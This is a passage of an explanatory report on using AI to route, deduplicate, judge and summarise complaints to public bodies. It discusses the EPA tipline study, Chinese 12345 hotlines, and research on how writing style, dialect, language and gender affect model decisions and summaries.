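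Linking contacts from the same person is probably the hardest part. Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) states that the agency receives 25 to 32 million calls a year from only 16 to 17 million unique callers, because many people call repeatedly. An agency that can't link contacts doesn't know whether 4,000 chats came from 4,000 people or from 1,000 people who each tried four times. It also can't tell whether someone who left after an answer was satisfied or called the next morning.

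The English ombudsman tells people not to enter personal information, so staff can't match chats to complaints by name. A chatbot could give each conversation a reference number and pass it to the complaint form when the person follows the link. In the example, staff handling the 40 complaints could then open the linked chats, see that all 40 people had received the same reply about repayments, and search for the other 3,960 people who received it.

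## Sorting and routing complaints

After recording a complaint, an agency has to decide whether the problem falls within its remit and which office should deal with it. In Beijing, part of that work now happens during the call. 法治日报's *走进北京12345热线大厅 感受接诉即办的数智与温度* (2026) describes a resident who called 12345, the number Chinese cities use for government enquiries and complaints, to report noise from a building site. While the operator typed in the details, an AI assistant looked up which questions to ask, then summarised the complaint and recommended an office to handle it. When the call ended, the system generated a standard ticket and sent it to the local subdistrict.

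### How a model chooses a category

A model can be trained to sort complaints using past cases that staff have labelled, for instance as relevant or irrelevant. It predicts a label for each case, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the label that staff chose more likely. The trained model gives each new complaint a score between 0 and 1, which the agency compares with its threshold. A complaint that scores 0.70 for relevance would reach staff if the threshold were 0.53, but not if it were 0.86. When there are many categories, the system usually picks the one with the highest score.

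A score of 0.70 means a 70% chance that the complaint is relevant only if the model is well calibrated, so that about seven in ten of the complaints it scores at 0.70 are relevant. An agency needs to check this on past cases before it can predict the effects of a threshold.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's tipline

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) receives thousands of tips a year through a web form called "Report a Violation". About 8% of its open criminal cases began with one of these tips. Its Criminal Division handles serious environmental crimes and intentional violations, and its Civil Division handles the rest. In *Not Your Typical Government Tipline* (2025), Majumder, Li and colleagues worked with the agency to test whether language models could sort the tips better than its existing rule.

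That rule depends only on the boxes people tick. If someone marks a violation as intentional or reports certain high-risk features, the tip goes to the Criminal Division, and all other tips go to the Civil Division. The rule cannot filter out tips that fall outside the agency's remit, and it sends 84% of all tips to the Criminal Division although only 19% are criminal matters. Desk officers told the researchers that they spend over an hour on an average day removing irrelevant tips and two hours processing and re-routing the others.

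The researchers had 19,109 past tips: 1,371 that staff had judged irrelevant, 12,958 that ended up with the Civil Division and 4,780 with the Criminal Division. They trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model. One copy filters out irrelevant tips, and the other sends the rest to one of the two divisions. Both read only what people wrote in their own words, not the tick boxes.

The researchers tested the models on unseen tips by dividing the data into five parts and holding back a different part in each of five rounds. They then weighted the results to match a typical year, which they estimated at 1,645 irrelevant tips, 2,592 civil ones and 1,006 criminal ones.

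| | Form-based rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Tips handled correctly at the first attempt | 31.8% | 82.4% |
| Criminal tips sent straight to the Criminal Division (recall) | 98.5% | 79.2% |
| Civil tips sent straight to the Civil Division (recall) | 26.1% | 84.9% |
| Criminal Division's tips that are criminal (precision) | 22.5% | 70.5% |
| Tips the Criminal Division receives per year | 4,399 | 1,132 |
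| Irrelevant tips that staff read per year | 1,645 | 321 |
| Relevant tips discarded before anyone reads them, per year | 0 | 101 |

The models removed 80.5% of irrelevant tips, which accounts for part of the rise in accuracy. The old rule had no filter, so it got every irrelevant tip wrong and could not have exceeded 69% accuracy even if it had sent every relevant tip to the right division. Most of the remaining gain comes from civil tips, nearly three quarters of which used to start in the wrong division.

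Much of the improvement seems to come from using the text at all. Mistral-7B chose correctly between the two divisions 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a language model less than a fiftieth of its size and 79.0% for an older method based on word frequencies.

Recall for criminal tips fell by 19 percentage points, from 98.5% under the old rule. High recall alone doesn't show that a rule sorts tips well, because a rule that sent every tip to the Criminal Division would have scored 100%. The agency could restore the old recall by lowering the router's threshold. In that case, 41.7% of the division's tips would be criminal, compared with 22.5% under the old rule. The division's workload would fall by almost half, from 4,399 tips a year to about 2,400, and the agency would misroute no more criminal tips than it did under the old rule.

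### Misrouted and discarded tips

The models would send about 200 criminal tips a year to the Civil Division by mistake, where a desk officer would read them and could forward them. About ten more a year would fail the relevance filter, and nobody would read them. The table counts both as errors, although discarding a tip may lose the whole case rather than just delay it.

Majumder and colleagues did not measure how long re-routing delays a tip. A delay of a day would matter little for most violations, but a month could allow someone to remove the evidence. The old rule also caused delays, mainly to civil tips. Together, the divisions had to re-route about 1,930 relevant tips a year under the old rule and would re-route about 500 with the models.

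The researchers read 100 tips that the router had sent to the wrong division and found that the criminal ones often lacked clear signs of intent. The people who submitted them may have ticked the box for an intentional violation without repeating this in the description, and the model isn't given the checkbox answer. Giving the model both the answer and the description might help it route some of these tips correctly.

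The researchers also read all 159 relevant tips that the filter discarded in their test. Thirteen were criminal matters, including whistleblower reports and allegations of corruption. A whistleblower's tip can be among the most valuable a regulator receives, because an insider may know things that no neighbour could see. It may also differ from most of the tips the model learned from, since an employee who writes that a manager altered test results might never mention a spill or a smell.

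The agency recorded the other 146 as civil matters, but only 12 seemed to call for action. Most of those 12 concerned chemical spraying on people's property or contamination from spills. Most of the 146 were conspiracy theories, incoherent messages or complaints outside the agency's remit, such as quarrels between neighbours. If the same proportions hold in a typical year, about 18 of the 101 discarded tips would matter. That estimate is rough because it relies on the researchers' own reading and on small numbers.

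### What a lower threshold costs

The 101 lost tips result from a threshold of 0.86, which the researchers chose because it gave the highest F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall. An agency that considers one kind of error worse than the other should choose a different threshold. The researchers calculate that if missing a relevant tip were 20 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, the best threshold would be 0.14. The filter would then discard only 8 relevant tips a year, but staff would read 632 irrelevant ones.

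The total cost of a threshold is

(relevant tips discarded × cost of a miss) + irrelevant tips read,

where the cost of reading one irrelevant tip is 1. The table applies this to four thresholds. The figures for 0.53 and 0.99 come from applying the study's error rates to a typical year.

| Threshold | Relevant tips discarded | Irrelevant tips read | All tips read | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
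|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 8 | 632 | 4,222 | 640 | 792 |
| 0.53 | 40 | 470 | 4,028 | 510 | 1,270 |
| 0.86 | 101 | 321 | 3,818 | 422 | 2,341 |
| 0.99 | 565 | 138 | 3,171 | 703 | 11,438 |

Of these four thresholds, 0.86 is best if missing a relevant tip is as bad as reading an irrelevant one, but hardly any regulator would believe that. Lowering the threshold from 0.86 to 0.14 catches 93 more relevant tips and adds 311 irrelevant ones, so 0.14 is better than 0.86 if a miss is more than about 3.3 times (311 ÷ 93) as bad as reading an irrelevant tip.

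This calculation counts every tip that staff once labelled relevant as useful. If only about 18 in every 101 are, the lower threshold saves around 16 useful tips a year, and staff have to read about 24 useless ones to find each of them. That still seems worthwhile for an agency that looks for toxic spills. Staff would read 404 more tips a year, or about eight a week, than with the higher threshold, and the filter would still remove a fifth of all the tips they read now.

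Treating every missed tip as equally serious is a simplification, since a corruption report matters more than a complaint about a neighbour's bonfire. The agency could set a lower threshold for tips that mention an employer or an official. It could also put low-scoring tips at the end of the queue instead of discarding them, although this helps only if staff have time to read them.

### Past decisions as the standard

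In the tipline study, an answer counts as correct if it matches what the agency's staff decided at the time. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions may contain biases or inconsistencies. The 146 tips that staff recorded as civil matters confirm this, since they include chemtrail theories, which hold that aircraft secretly spray chemicals. The filter's decision to discard those tips was scored as an error, and discarding a serious tip that an officer had wrongly dismissed would have been scored as correct.

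The ignition switch case shows how misleading such a test could be. If the road safety regulator had trained a model on its screener's decisions, and the model had matched every one, it would have scored 100% for accuracy while setting aside 899 of the 926 complaints about the recalled cars. The test could not have shown which of those 899 described the faulty switch.

Labels can also record decisions staff made for administrative reasons. Chinese cities assess their offices on the share of hotline complaints resolved and callers satisfied. An office can apply to exclude an unreasonable complaint from these figures, and 中国新闻周刊's *能坚持做满两个月，已经算是老员工* (2026) reports that one northern city has 620 clauses that allow this. In some townships, officials apply to exclude up to 60% of complaints. An application may succeed one month and a similar one may fail the next, often without an explanation.

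One of the clauses covers callers who insult the operator. If a resident swears while reporting a burst pipe, the complaint could therefore be removed from the figures, and a filter trained on these records might treat swearing as a sign that the reported problem isn't real. A city would do better to have staff label a separate set of complaints only by whether the problem was real.

An agency's remit can also change. The EPA's records label as irrelevant a tip about a large generator that ran day and night, giving off fumes and keeping the neighbours awake. If many towns began to report such generators and the agency decided to take an interest, its filter would keep discarding the reports until somebody relabelled the old ones. Meanwhile, the problem might be a local authority's responsibility, but the authority never learns of it if the EPA discards the tip instead of passing it on.

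The test has two further limits. The irrelevant tips date from 2023 and 2024 and the relevant ones from 2018 to 2023, so the filter may partly have learned to tell recent topics from older ones. It was also trained on tips sent both before and after those in the test, which would be impossible in a working system. Training on tips up to 2021 and testing on those from 2022 and 2023 would better show how the router copes with change. A field trial, which the researchers recommend, could then measure delays and whether the agency detects more violations.

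### New problems have no category

A trained classifier can choose only from the labels it has learned. When none of them fits a complaint, the closest label may still score high enough to seem confident, because the score measures only how well that label fits compared with the others.

The 12345 hotlines in Guangdong, a province in southern China, use a single list of 4,691 complaint items under 14 broad headings, each with a standard name, a code and a responsible body, according to 肖 (2026), in *魏文涛：用AI推动热线治理从“经验治理”向“智慧治理”转型*. More than 30,000 offices handle the complaints. The shared list makes it much easier to compare towns, since all of them use the same name for the same problem. But officials can list only the problems they foresee, and complaints about an unforeseen problem may be split across several headings, which makes it harder to notice.

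Adding a category for everything else does not solve the problem, as an earlier experiment in Portugal illustrates. *Classification of Public Administration Complaints* (Caldeira, Nunes and Ribeiro, 2022) used 4,459 complaints about bodies under the Ministry of Justice. Staff had already summarized each complaint in an average of 16 words, so the classifier only had to choose the right body. Almost 60% of the complaints concerned one body, while six of the 17 labels had ten complaints or fewer, including one with a single complaint.

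The researchers merged the rarest labels into a group called "Others". One of their better classifiers was right 79% of the time overall, compared with about 60% for a rule that always chose the largest body. But it put about 36 of the test complaints in "Others" when only four of them belonged there, and it missed three of the seven that did. Complaints in such a group have little in common except rarity, so a model has little to learn from.

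Caldeira and colleagues created more examples of complaints with rare labels by translating existing ones into five other languages and back into Portuguese, which changed the wording. Overall accuracy rose to 89%, and accuracy for the smaller categories rose from 29% to 58%. The method needs existing complaints to translate, so it helps with rare problems the agency already knows about but can't help with new ones.

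Current language models have an advantage with new categories, since an agency can add one by describing it in the prompt. By contrast, the EPA's router performed much worse when the researchers gave it only a quarter of the training tips, and a new category has almost no tips to train on. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested the prompt-based approach on 300 messages that patients had sent to a medical website. The models had to decide whether each patient could manage at home or needed a routine appointment, an urgent review or emergency care.

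The best prompted model, given only 12 examples, scored 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights all four categories equally. A conventional classifier trained on 700 messages scored 0.378, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and another language model had supplied the classifier's training labels. Neither score is high enough to justify relying on a model alone. All the prompted models were small, and larger, newer ones would probably do better.

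An agency might also have two models sort each complaint and ask staff to read the ones the models sort differently. In the same study, agreement between two models was a reliable sign that they were right when both chose care at home, but not when both chose urgent review. Care at home was also the right answer for 48% of the messages, which made it easier for both models to get right. Two models with similar training may make the same mistake, especially on a problem that neither has seen before. Even a perfect prompt can't include a category for a new problem until somebody notices the problem and writes the category. *Proactive Complaint Management in Public Sector Informatics Using AI* (Paixão, Marcos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that groups complaints with similar meanings even if people use different words, which could bring a new problem to an analyst's attention sooner.

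### Corrections that never arrive

When a Civil Division officer forwards a tip to the Criminal Division, the agency gains a corrected label. It can count these corrections to measure how well the router works, and use them to train a better one. A discarded tip never produces a correction, because no officer reads it. At the 0.86 threshold, the EPA's filter would discard about 1,425 tips a year, and the agency's records would not show that 101 of them were relevant.

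Retraining a filter that wrongly discards whistleblower reports can make the problem worse. Suppose an agency receives 30 such reports and its filter discards ten. If the agency labels everything discarded as irrelevant when it trains the next version, a third of the whistleblower reports will have the wrong label, and the new filter will probably discard more of them. If it leaves the discarded tips out, the new filter will have only the other 20 whistleblower reports to learn from. To prevent this, the agency needs someone to read at least a random sample of the discarded tips.

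Rules about who must handle a complaint can remove corrections too. According to 南方日报's *当好营商环境“总客服* (2026), the first office to receive a complaint in Guangdong may not, in principle, send it back, and must coordinate with any other departments involved. This protects people from being passed from one office to another. But if a model sends a complaint to the wrong office, the complaint may stay there, and a model later trained on the records would learn from that mistake as if it were correct. The province has a procedure for settling disputes over responsibility, and its rulings could supply some of the missing corrections.

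Published accuracy figures for these hotlines are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Shenzhen, one of Guangdong's largest cities, staff used to choose from more than 4,000 categories and often chose wrongly. China Telecom, which supplies AI for the city's complaints system, says the system now sends more than 95% of complaints to the right department (潘, 2026, *用数字温度守护民生 广东全面启动深化12345热线平台“即接即办”改革*). In the city's Futian district, the district's own system routes 89% of complaints automatically, with an accuracy of 82% (刘, 2026, *民生类案调研一天办结 福田区43类AI数智员工赋能政务提质增效*).

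Futian receives just over 200 complaints a day. If the 82% refers to complaints that the system routes itself, about 178 of every 200 are routed automatically and 32 of those go to the wrong place. At 95% accuracy, only nine would. The two figures may describe different steps, such as routing to a city department and routing to a neighbourhood office, and neither report explains who decides whether a destination was right. If a routing counts as correct when the receiving office doesn't return the complaint, a ban on returns would raise the measured accuracy without improving any routing decisions.

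Automatic routing can still be worthwhile at 82% accuracy. Four employees used to route Futian's complaints by hand, only on working days, so a complaint made on a Friday night waited until Monday. The system works around the clock. Most people whose complaints it misroutes on a Friday may be no worse off than before, if the wrong office forwards them on Monday.

### What merging duplicates erases

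Several people often report the same broken streetlight, but the agency needs to send only one repair crew. Shenzhen's system compares the meaning of each new complaint with earlier ones and merges those that appear to concern the same problem. 潘 reports that this has reduced repeat complaints by 89%. Merging can also protect offices from organised campaigns. 中国新闻周刊 reports that fans who disagreed about the arrangements for a boy band's concert in Xuzhou made 48,000 calls to 12345. A city gains nothing by opening a separate case for each such call.

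If a merged record keeps only one description, the city can no longer tell whether two people or two hundred complained. It also loses the intervals between reports, which the New York tree study used to estimate how readily each neighbourhood reports a problem. A later caller may also have given the only useful detail, such as the hour at which a smell of gas appears.

Merging is riskier still when complaints are similar but concern separate incidents. In the earlier example, a benefits office wrongly demanded £80 from 20,000 people, and 40 of them completed a complaint form. Their complaints would have much the same meaning, especially if several people used a chatbot to write them. If a system merged all 40 into one case, the office might correct one account and close the case, leaving the other 39 people to pay money they did not owe.

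The warning would almost disappear too. With a background of 400 complaints a week, 40 new ones are twice the ordinary variation. If the system counts them as one, the ratio of new complaints to ordinary variation falls from 2 to 0.05. Merging would also shrink the background, but even if it cut that by 89%, to 44, the ratio would reach only 0.15. Complaints about a new fault tend to resemble one another, so merging removes more of them than of the miscellaneous complaints around them.

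Grouping complaints is still useful. A group of 40 nearly identical complaints would be much easier to notice than 40 scattered among 400, as long as the system records the group's size. It should also record how many different people complained and when, and keep every original text and the place it concerns. The number of people matters because some callers complain repeatedly. An official in an eastern Chinese town told 中国新闻周刊 that one person might account for 30 of about 100 complaints in a month.

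Guangdong's system has labeled more than 100 million complaints by subject, responsible body, place, the kind of person affected and the type of event. According to 南方日报, more than 300 monitoring models then search for patterns, such as repeated complaints about one stretch of road or the same problem in several districts. These models can measure the scale of a problem only if the system labels complaints before merging them, or records the number of reports in the merged case.

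Beijing shows why complaint counts matter for policy. 北京日报's *一条热线“跑”出城市治理新速度* (2026) reports that the city's 12345 hotline has received about 200 million requests in just over seven years. Under a scheme called "one topic a month", the city selects problems that many residents share and looks for their causes. It has tackled more than 70 such problems and introduced over 500 policies to address them. If merging complaints reduced a widespread problem to a handful of cases, the city might never select it.

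Guangdong's share of repeat complaints fell by 79.5% after the province introduced models to identify and deal with repeated and malicious complaints, an official told 肖. Offices may have begun to solve more problems at the first attempt, or the models may have merged or set aside complaints that people continued to make. The difference matters because people often complain again when the first answer did not help. A hotline operator told 中国新闻周刊 that some callers ring more than a hundred times a day just to shout at staff, usually because a problem they reported long ago remains unsolved. The province could take a random sample of a few hundred repeat complaints that were merged or set aside and check whether anybody had fixed the original problem.

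## How writing style affects the treatment of a complaint

A model that sorts or decides complaints works from people's wording, which varies even when the facts are the same. Mrs E might have written, "My son's plan specifies nine hours of speech therapy a year, but he has received only four sessions since September." Another parent might have written, "hes meant to get 9 hrs speech therapy a yr and all weve had since sept is 4 sessions". The council would owe both children the same therapy, so both messages should get the same treatment.

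### One complaint in 36 styles

Linguists use the matched-guise method to find out whether people judge speakers by how they talk. In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues asked listeners to rate recorded voices, without telling them that each bilingual speaker appeared twice, once in each language. Any difference between a speaker's two ratings had to come from the language.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) applied this method to complaints from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. The models were told to change the style but keep every fact.

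Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy such as correcting a record, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged its own rewrites. The third system, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy, and Priest counted a complaint as winning money if the probability of money passed a threshold. Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints set aside for that test.

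### Group gaps and unstable decisions

The systems were slightly more generous to complaints written in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status people. Urban, suburban and rural styles made no detectable difference. Across the 1,000 complaints, the largest gap between groups in the share awarded money was 0.47 percentage points, between the college and high-school styles when GPT-4o-mini judged them. That model awarded money in 8.6% of cases.

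When Priest added 2,000 complaints from an earlier, exploratory stage, the largest gap was between high-status and low-status styles. The low-status versions won money 0.84 percentage points less often, a relative drop of 8.3%. Among 100,000 people, a gap of that size would mean 840 fewer payments.

Individual decisions varied more. GPT-4o-mini made different monetary decisions on two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% for Jev. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini awarded money to some of the 36 versions and refused it to others.

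The gap between groups can be small despite this instability because most of the changes cancel out. Suppose 10,000 complaints each have a college version and a high-school version, and the two versions get different monetary decisions in 380 cases (3.8%). If only the college version gets money in 214 of those cases and only the high-school version does in 166, the gap between the groups is about 0.5 points, even though the wording determined the outcome for all 380 people.

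Some of the instability did not come from wording, since Jev's preferred remedy changed 2.5% of the time when it scored an identical text twice. Jev's probability of a monetary award also varied between versions of the same complaint. Nearly half of that variation came from which of the two models had rewritten the complaint, while effects of age, place, education and status that appeared in both models' rewrites explained only about 1.6%. If the same is true of real complaints, a person's choice of chatbot could matter more than their own writing style.

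Priest also checked that the systems responded to facts. In 200 complaints, one edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. Outcomes for the two edits differed by 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

This is good evidence that the systems mostly based their judgments on what had happened. But the ratios depend on how drastic the edits were, and moving the blame from the bank to the customer is a very drastic edit. The ratios also use average style gaps, in which opposite changes cancel out, so we can learn little from them about how often style alters one person's result.

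### What bias and instability do to complaint counts

A steady bias changes whose problems an agency sees, and collecting more complaints does not correct it. Suppose 400 people who write formally and 400 who write informally report the same fault, and a model marks 50% of the formal complaints and 45% of the informal ones as serious. The expected counts are 200 and 180, and random variation typically moves each by about 10. With ten times as many complaints, the expected counts are 2,000 and 1,800, and the random variation is about 32. That variation is smaller relative to the counts, but the informal writers' count is still 10% too low.

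A bias as small as the ones Priest found would have a limited effect on detection. In the earlier example, 40 new complaints on a background of 100 had an 81% chance of setting off an alarm in a given week. If a filter lost 8.3% of the new complaints because of their style, the chance would fall to 73%. If residents instead sent only a third of the 40 complaints, matching the widest gap in reporting between New York's neighbourhoods, the chance would be about 6%.

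Instability matters most when an agency relies on a single report, such as the Wisconsin trooper's account of the ignition switch, because there are no similar reports to offset a bad decision. Errors also stop averaging out when many people use the same wording. If a thousand customers use the same chatbot to describe a fault, their complaints might be very similar, and a model that misjudges one could misjudge most of them.

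### Rewriting every complaint in one style

An agency could try to remove the influence of style by rewriting complaints before a model decides them. Priest tested this on 500 of the complaints, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite all 36 versions of each in plain, polite English with events in chronological order.

On the three-step scale of remedies, the rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%. The gaps in monetary awards alone shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. A repeat with 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions.

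Jev had slightly favoured the older and college-educated styles, but after the same rewriting it favoured the younger and high-school styles by almost as much. An agency that tested the method on one model could therefore introduce a new bias by using it with another.

The plain style also did not make individual decisions detectably more consistent. Priest suggests this is because each rewrite is a new wording. Rewriting every version in three different styles and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of conflicting monetary decisions only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change that could be due to chance.

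The rewritten complaints were also more formal and less emotional. Distress can be a sign that someone is vulnerable, so Priest recommends giving the rewritten version only to the automated system and keeping the original for the record and for staff.

### Facts that change in the rewriting

Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared a sample of the original complaints with their rewrites in the 36 styles. Claude Opus 5.5 found that 3.3% of the rewrites changed the facts in a way that could affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 found that 11.7% did. The changes mostly concerned amounts, responsibility, how certain the writer was, and which events or organisations were involved.

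The true rate of changed facts is uncertain because both auditors flagged the same rewrite in only 1.8% of cases. Each had caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits about bank errors and customers' mistakes, but those were much easier to spot. The changed facts explain little of the instability in monetary decisions. GPT-4o-mini gave two versions of a complaint different decisions 4.7% of the time among rewrites that passed the audit, compared with 5.0% among all versions of the same complaints.

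Rewriting in the single plain style changed facts less often. At least one auditor flagged 6.5% of those texts, and both flagged 0.2%. At those rates, an office that rewrote 10,000 complaints a year would produce 650 texts with a possible error, including 20 that both auditors would flag. A wrong amount could cost one person money, while a wrong date could also hide when a fault began. An ordinary computer program can catch some of these errors by comparing the numbers in the original and the rewrite, as Priest did for dollar amounts and years.

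Priest's styles are a language model's imitations of how, for instance, a young person of low status writes, so real letters could have larger or smaller effects. All the complaints were in English, and much stronger models than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are now available. The study had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it measured consistency, not accuracy.

### Dialect

The study did not test dialects, but earlier research had found prejudice against dialect speakers. In 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models the same statements in Standard American English and African American English and asked for adjectives to describe the speaker. The models described speakers of African American English more negatively, according to *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026).

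Later studies have found similar patterns. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models linked both African American English and a Nigerian vernacular to more negative adjectives relevant to housing. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found bias in decisions as well as adjectives, and the bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect. A complaints office would therefore do better not to label a message as dialect before a model assesses it.

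Newer models may not solve the problem. Oldenhof and colleagues studied Straattaal, a Dutch street language that people associate with migrants, and found that larger and newer models made this association more strongly. But an association doesn't necessarily change a decision, and none of these studies used complaints to public bodies.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reports the test closest to a public service. Two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, answered identical questions about eligibility for US government benefits, each placed after a real person's conversation with a chatbot. The models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified, although each question supplied all the relevant details. Some people may have mentioned their gender in the earlier conversation, so writing style may explain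 only part of the difference.

### Urgency and language

Evidence on urgency comes mainly from medicine and emergency services. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered the style of patients' messages and asked models whether the patients could manage at home. Typos changed the advice in about 7% of cases, hesitant wording in 10% and colourful language in 13%. The models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that changes of style affected models' decisions more than those of medical students. Human readers are inconsistent too, however, and the students agreed with one another less often than the models did.

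In emergency triage, too, models can change their ratings about equally often but differ in bias. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in descriptions of emergency cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its urgency rating in 12.0% of cases and Gemini-3-Flash in 11.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1's changes disadvantaged women 2.15 times as often as men, compared with 1.34 times for Gemini-3-Flash.

Clear facts seem to reduce bias. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to rank simulated police calls that differed only in someone's stated race, gender or religious appearance. The differences in urgency were largest when the seriousness of the incident was ambiguous and mostly disappeared when it was clear. If clear facts also reduce bias based on writing style, forms with specific questions would make the treatment of complaints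 fairer as well as easier to check.

The language a complaint is written in can matter much more than its style. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) gave a model the same report of a major gas leak in several languages. It rated the leak "critical" in English, "medium" in Chinese, "low" in Marathi and "not urgent" in Amharic, whereas people who rated such reports in four other languages and in English gave broadly consistent ratings. The model was a very small version of Llama 3.2 that officially supports only eight languages, so the result is a reason for caution with cheap models but weak evidence about the best ones.

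Complaints could instead be translated into English first, and the translation systems in the same study generally did better into English than out of it. But people don't always write in the form of a language that a system expects. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited an American emergency call centre whose text service advertised translation from 55 languages. In their test, the service had trouble with Arabic dialects and could recognise Nepali only in its traditional script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The centre had received no data on the system's accuracy, and people texting could not correct the translation because they could not see it.

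*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) measured how the use of Latin letters affected language models' handling of 3,153 real health messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. On average, four leading models recognised almost the same share of emergencies in Latin letters (65%) as in the traditional scripts (67%). However, they were more likely to say that an emergency message contained too little information when it was in Latin letters (19%) than when it was in a traditional script (12%). For messages that weren't emergencies, the figure rose from 13% in the traditional scripts to 25% in Latin letters. A complaints office that made the same error would ask people for details they had already given.

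This problem is easier to fix than differences in style. When GPT-4o converted the messages from Latin letters into the traditional script, two models that Khullar and colleagues tested recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. People who write in imperfect English may need other help. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found that 34 models gave lower-quality answers to less fluent requests for help with writing. The models corrected misspellings but imitated weaknesses in vocabulary and organisation, so someone who asks a chatbot in halting English to draft a complaint may get a weaker one than a fluent speaker would.

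## What summaries leave out

A caseworker might read a paragraph about Mrs E's two sons before ringing her, and can open the file if the paragraph seems thin. The minister responsible for special education might read a page about ten thousand families, but can't read all their letters. If the page leaves out a problem, the minister can't tell from it which letters describe that problem.

### Care records with the gender changed

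When English social workers assess an older person for care, they write a short description of that person's needs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used Meta's Llama 3 to make a second version of 617 of these descriptions from a London council, changing only the person's gender (from Mrs Smith to Mr Smith, for example). Four models then summarized both versions at six lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries.

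Of the two newest models, both from 2024, Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Google's Gemma used 5% more words about physical health for men than for women (15,065 against 14,391) and 8% more about mental health. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair of summaries, the man went to hospital and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

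Gemma did this mainly by leaving things out. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had invented a diagnosis. Gemma also tended to open women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes", which took up words that could have described their conditions.

A supervisor who checked the woman's summary for false statements would find none, because she did have health complications. The supervisor would notice the omission only by comparing her summary with the original or with the man's summary. An analyst who searched the summaries for chest infections, perhaps to detect an outbreak in a care home, would find the man's case but miss the woman's.

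Rickman did not test whether social workers would offer women less care after reading these summaries, and most of the differences were a few percent on average. The descriptions were under 500 words, so the results may not hold for longer case files. Still, two models of the same age gave different results on the same records, so an office can't assume that a recent model is free of this bias. It could run the same gender swap on a few hundred of its own complaints before choosing a model.

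### Claims that grow

A summary can also make a claim broader than the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. It checked whether the summaries turned claims about particular patients into claims about patients in general, put past results in the present tense, or turned findings into recommendations. One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

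Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this kind. Such claims appeared in 65 to 80 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, depending on the prompt, in 46 to 87 of DeepSeek's and in 76 to 93 of Llama 3.3's. Anthropic's Claude models were closest to the originals, with 19 to 40.

Prompting the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with that prompt than with the others. Setting the models to give their least random output cut the odds by 76%.

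Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full-length medical articles with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries contained one, about 55% of the models' would. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, though summaries by a university press office might have been less careful.

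Three later studies used newer models, but none repeats this test. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which examined how people and models interpret general claims, advises caution in using ChatGPT-5 to summarize science. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence. By contrast, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on summarizing a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation, and its title states the result. That test was small, covering only one consensus statement, and all these models now have successors.

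In a complaint, the equivalent would be turning "X has had four online sessions since September" into "the council does not provide speech therapy". The second sentence makes a broader accusation and omits how many sessions X had and over what period. From forty summaries like it, an analyst could not tell whether the children had each missed one session or a year of them, or that the sessions all stopped in the same spring. Scientific abstracts are full of the qualifications that models tend to drop, so the rates for complaints could be quite different.

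### Canada's consultation on AI

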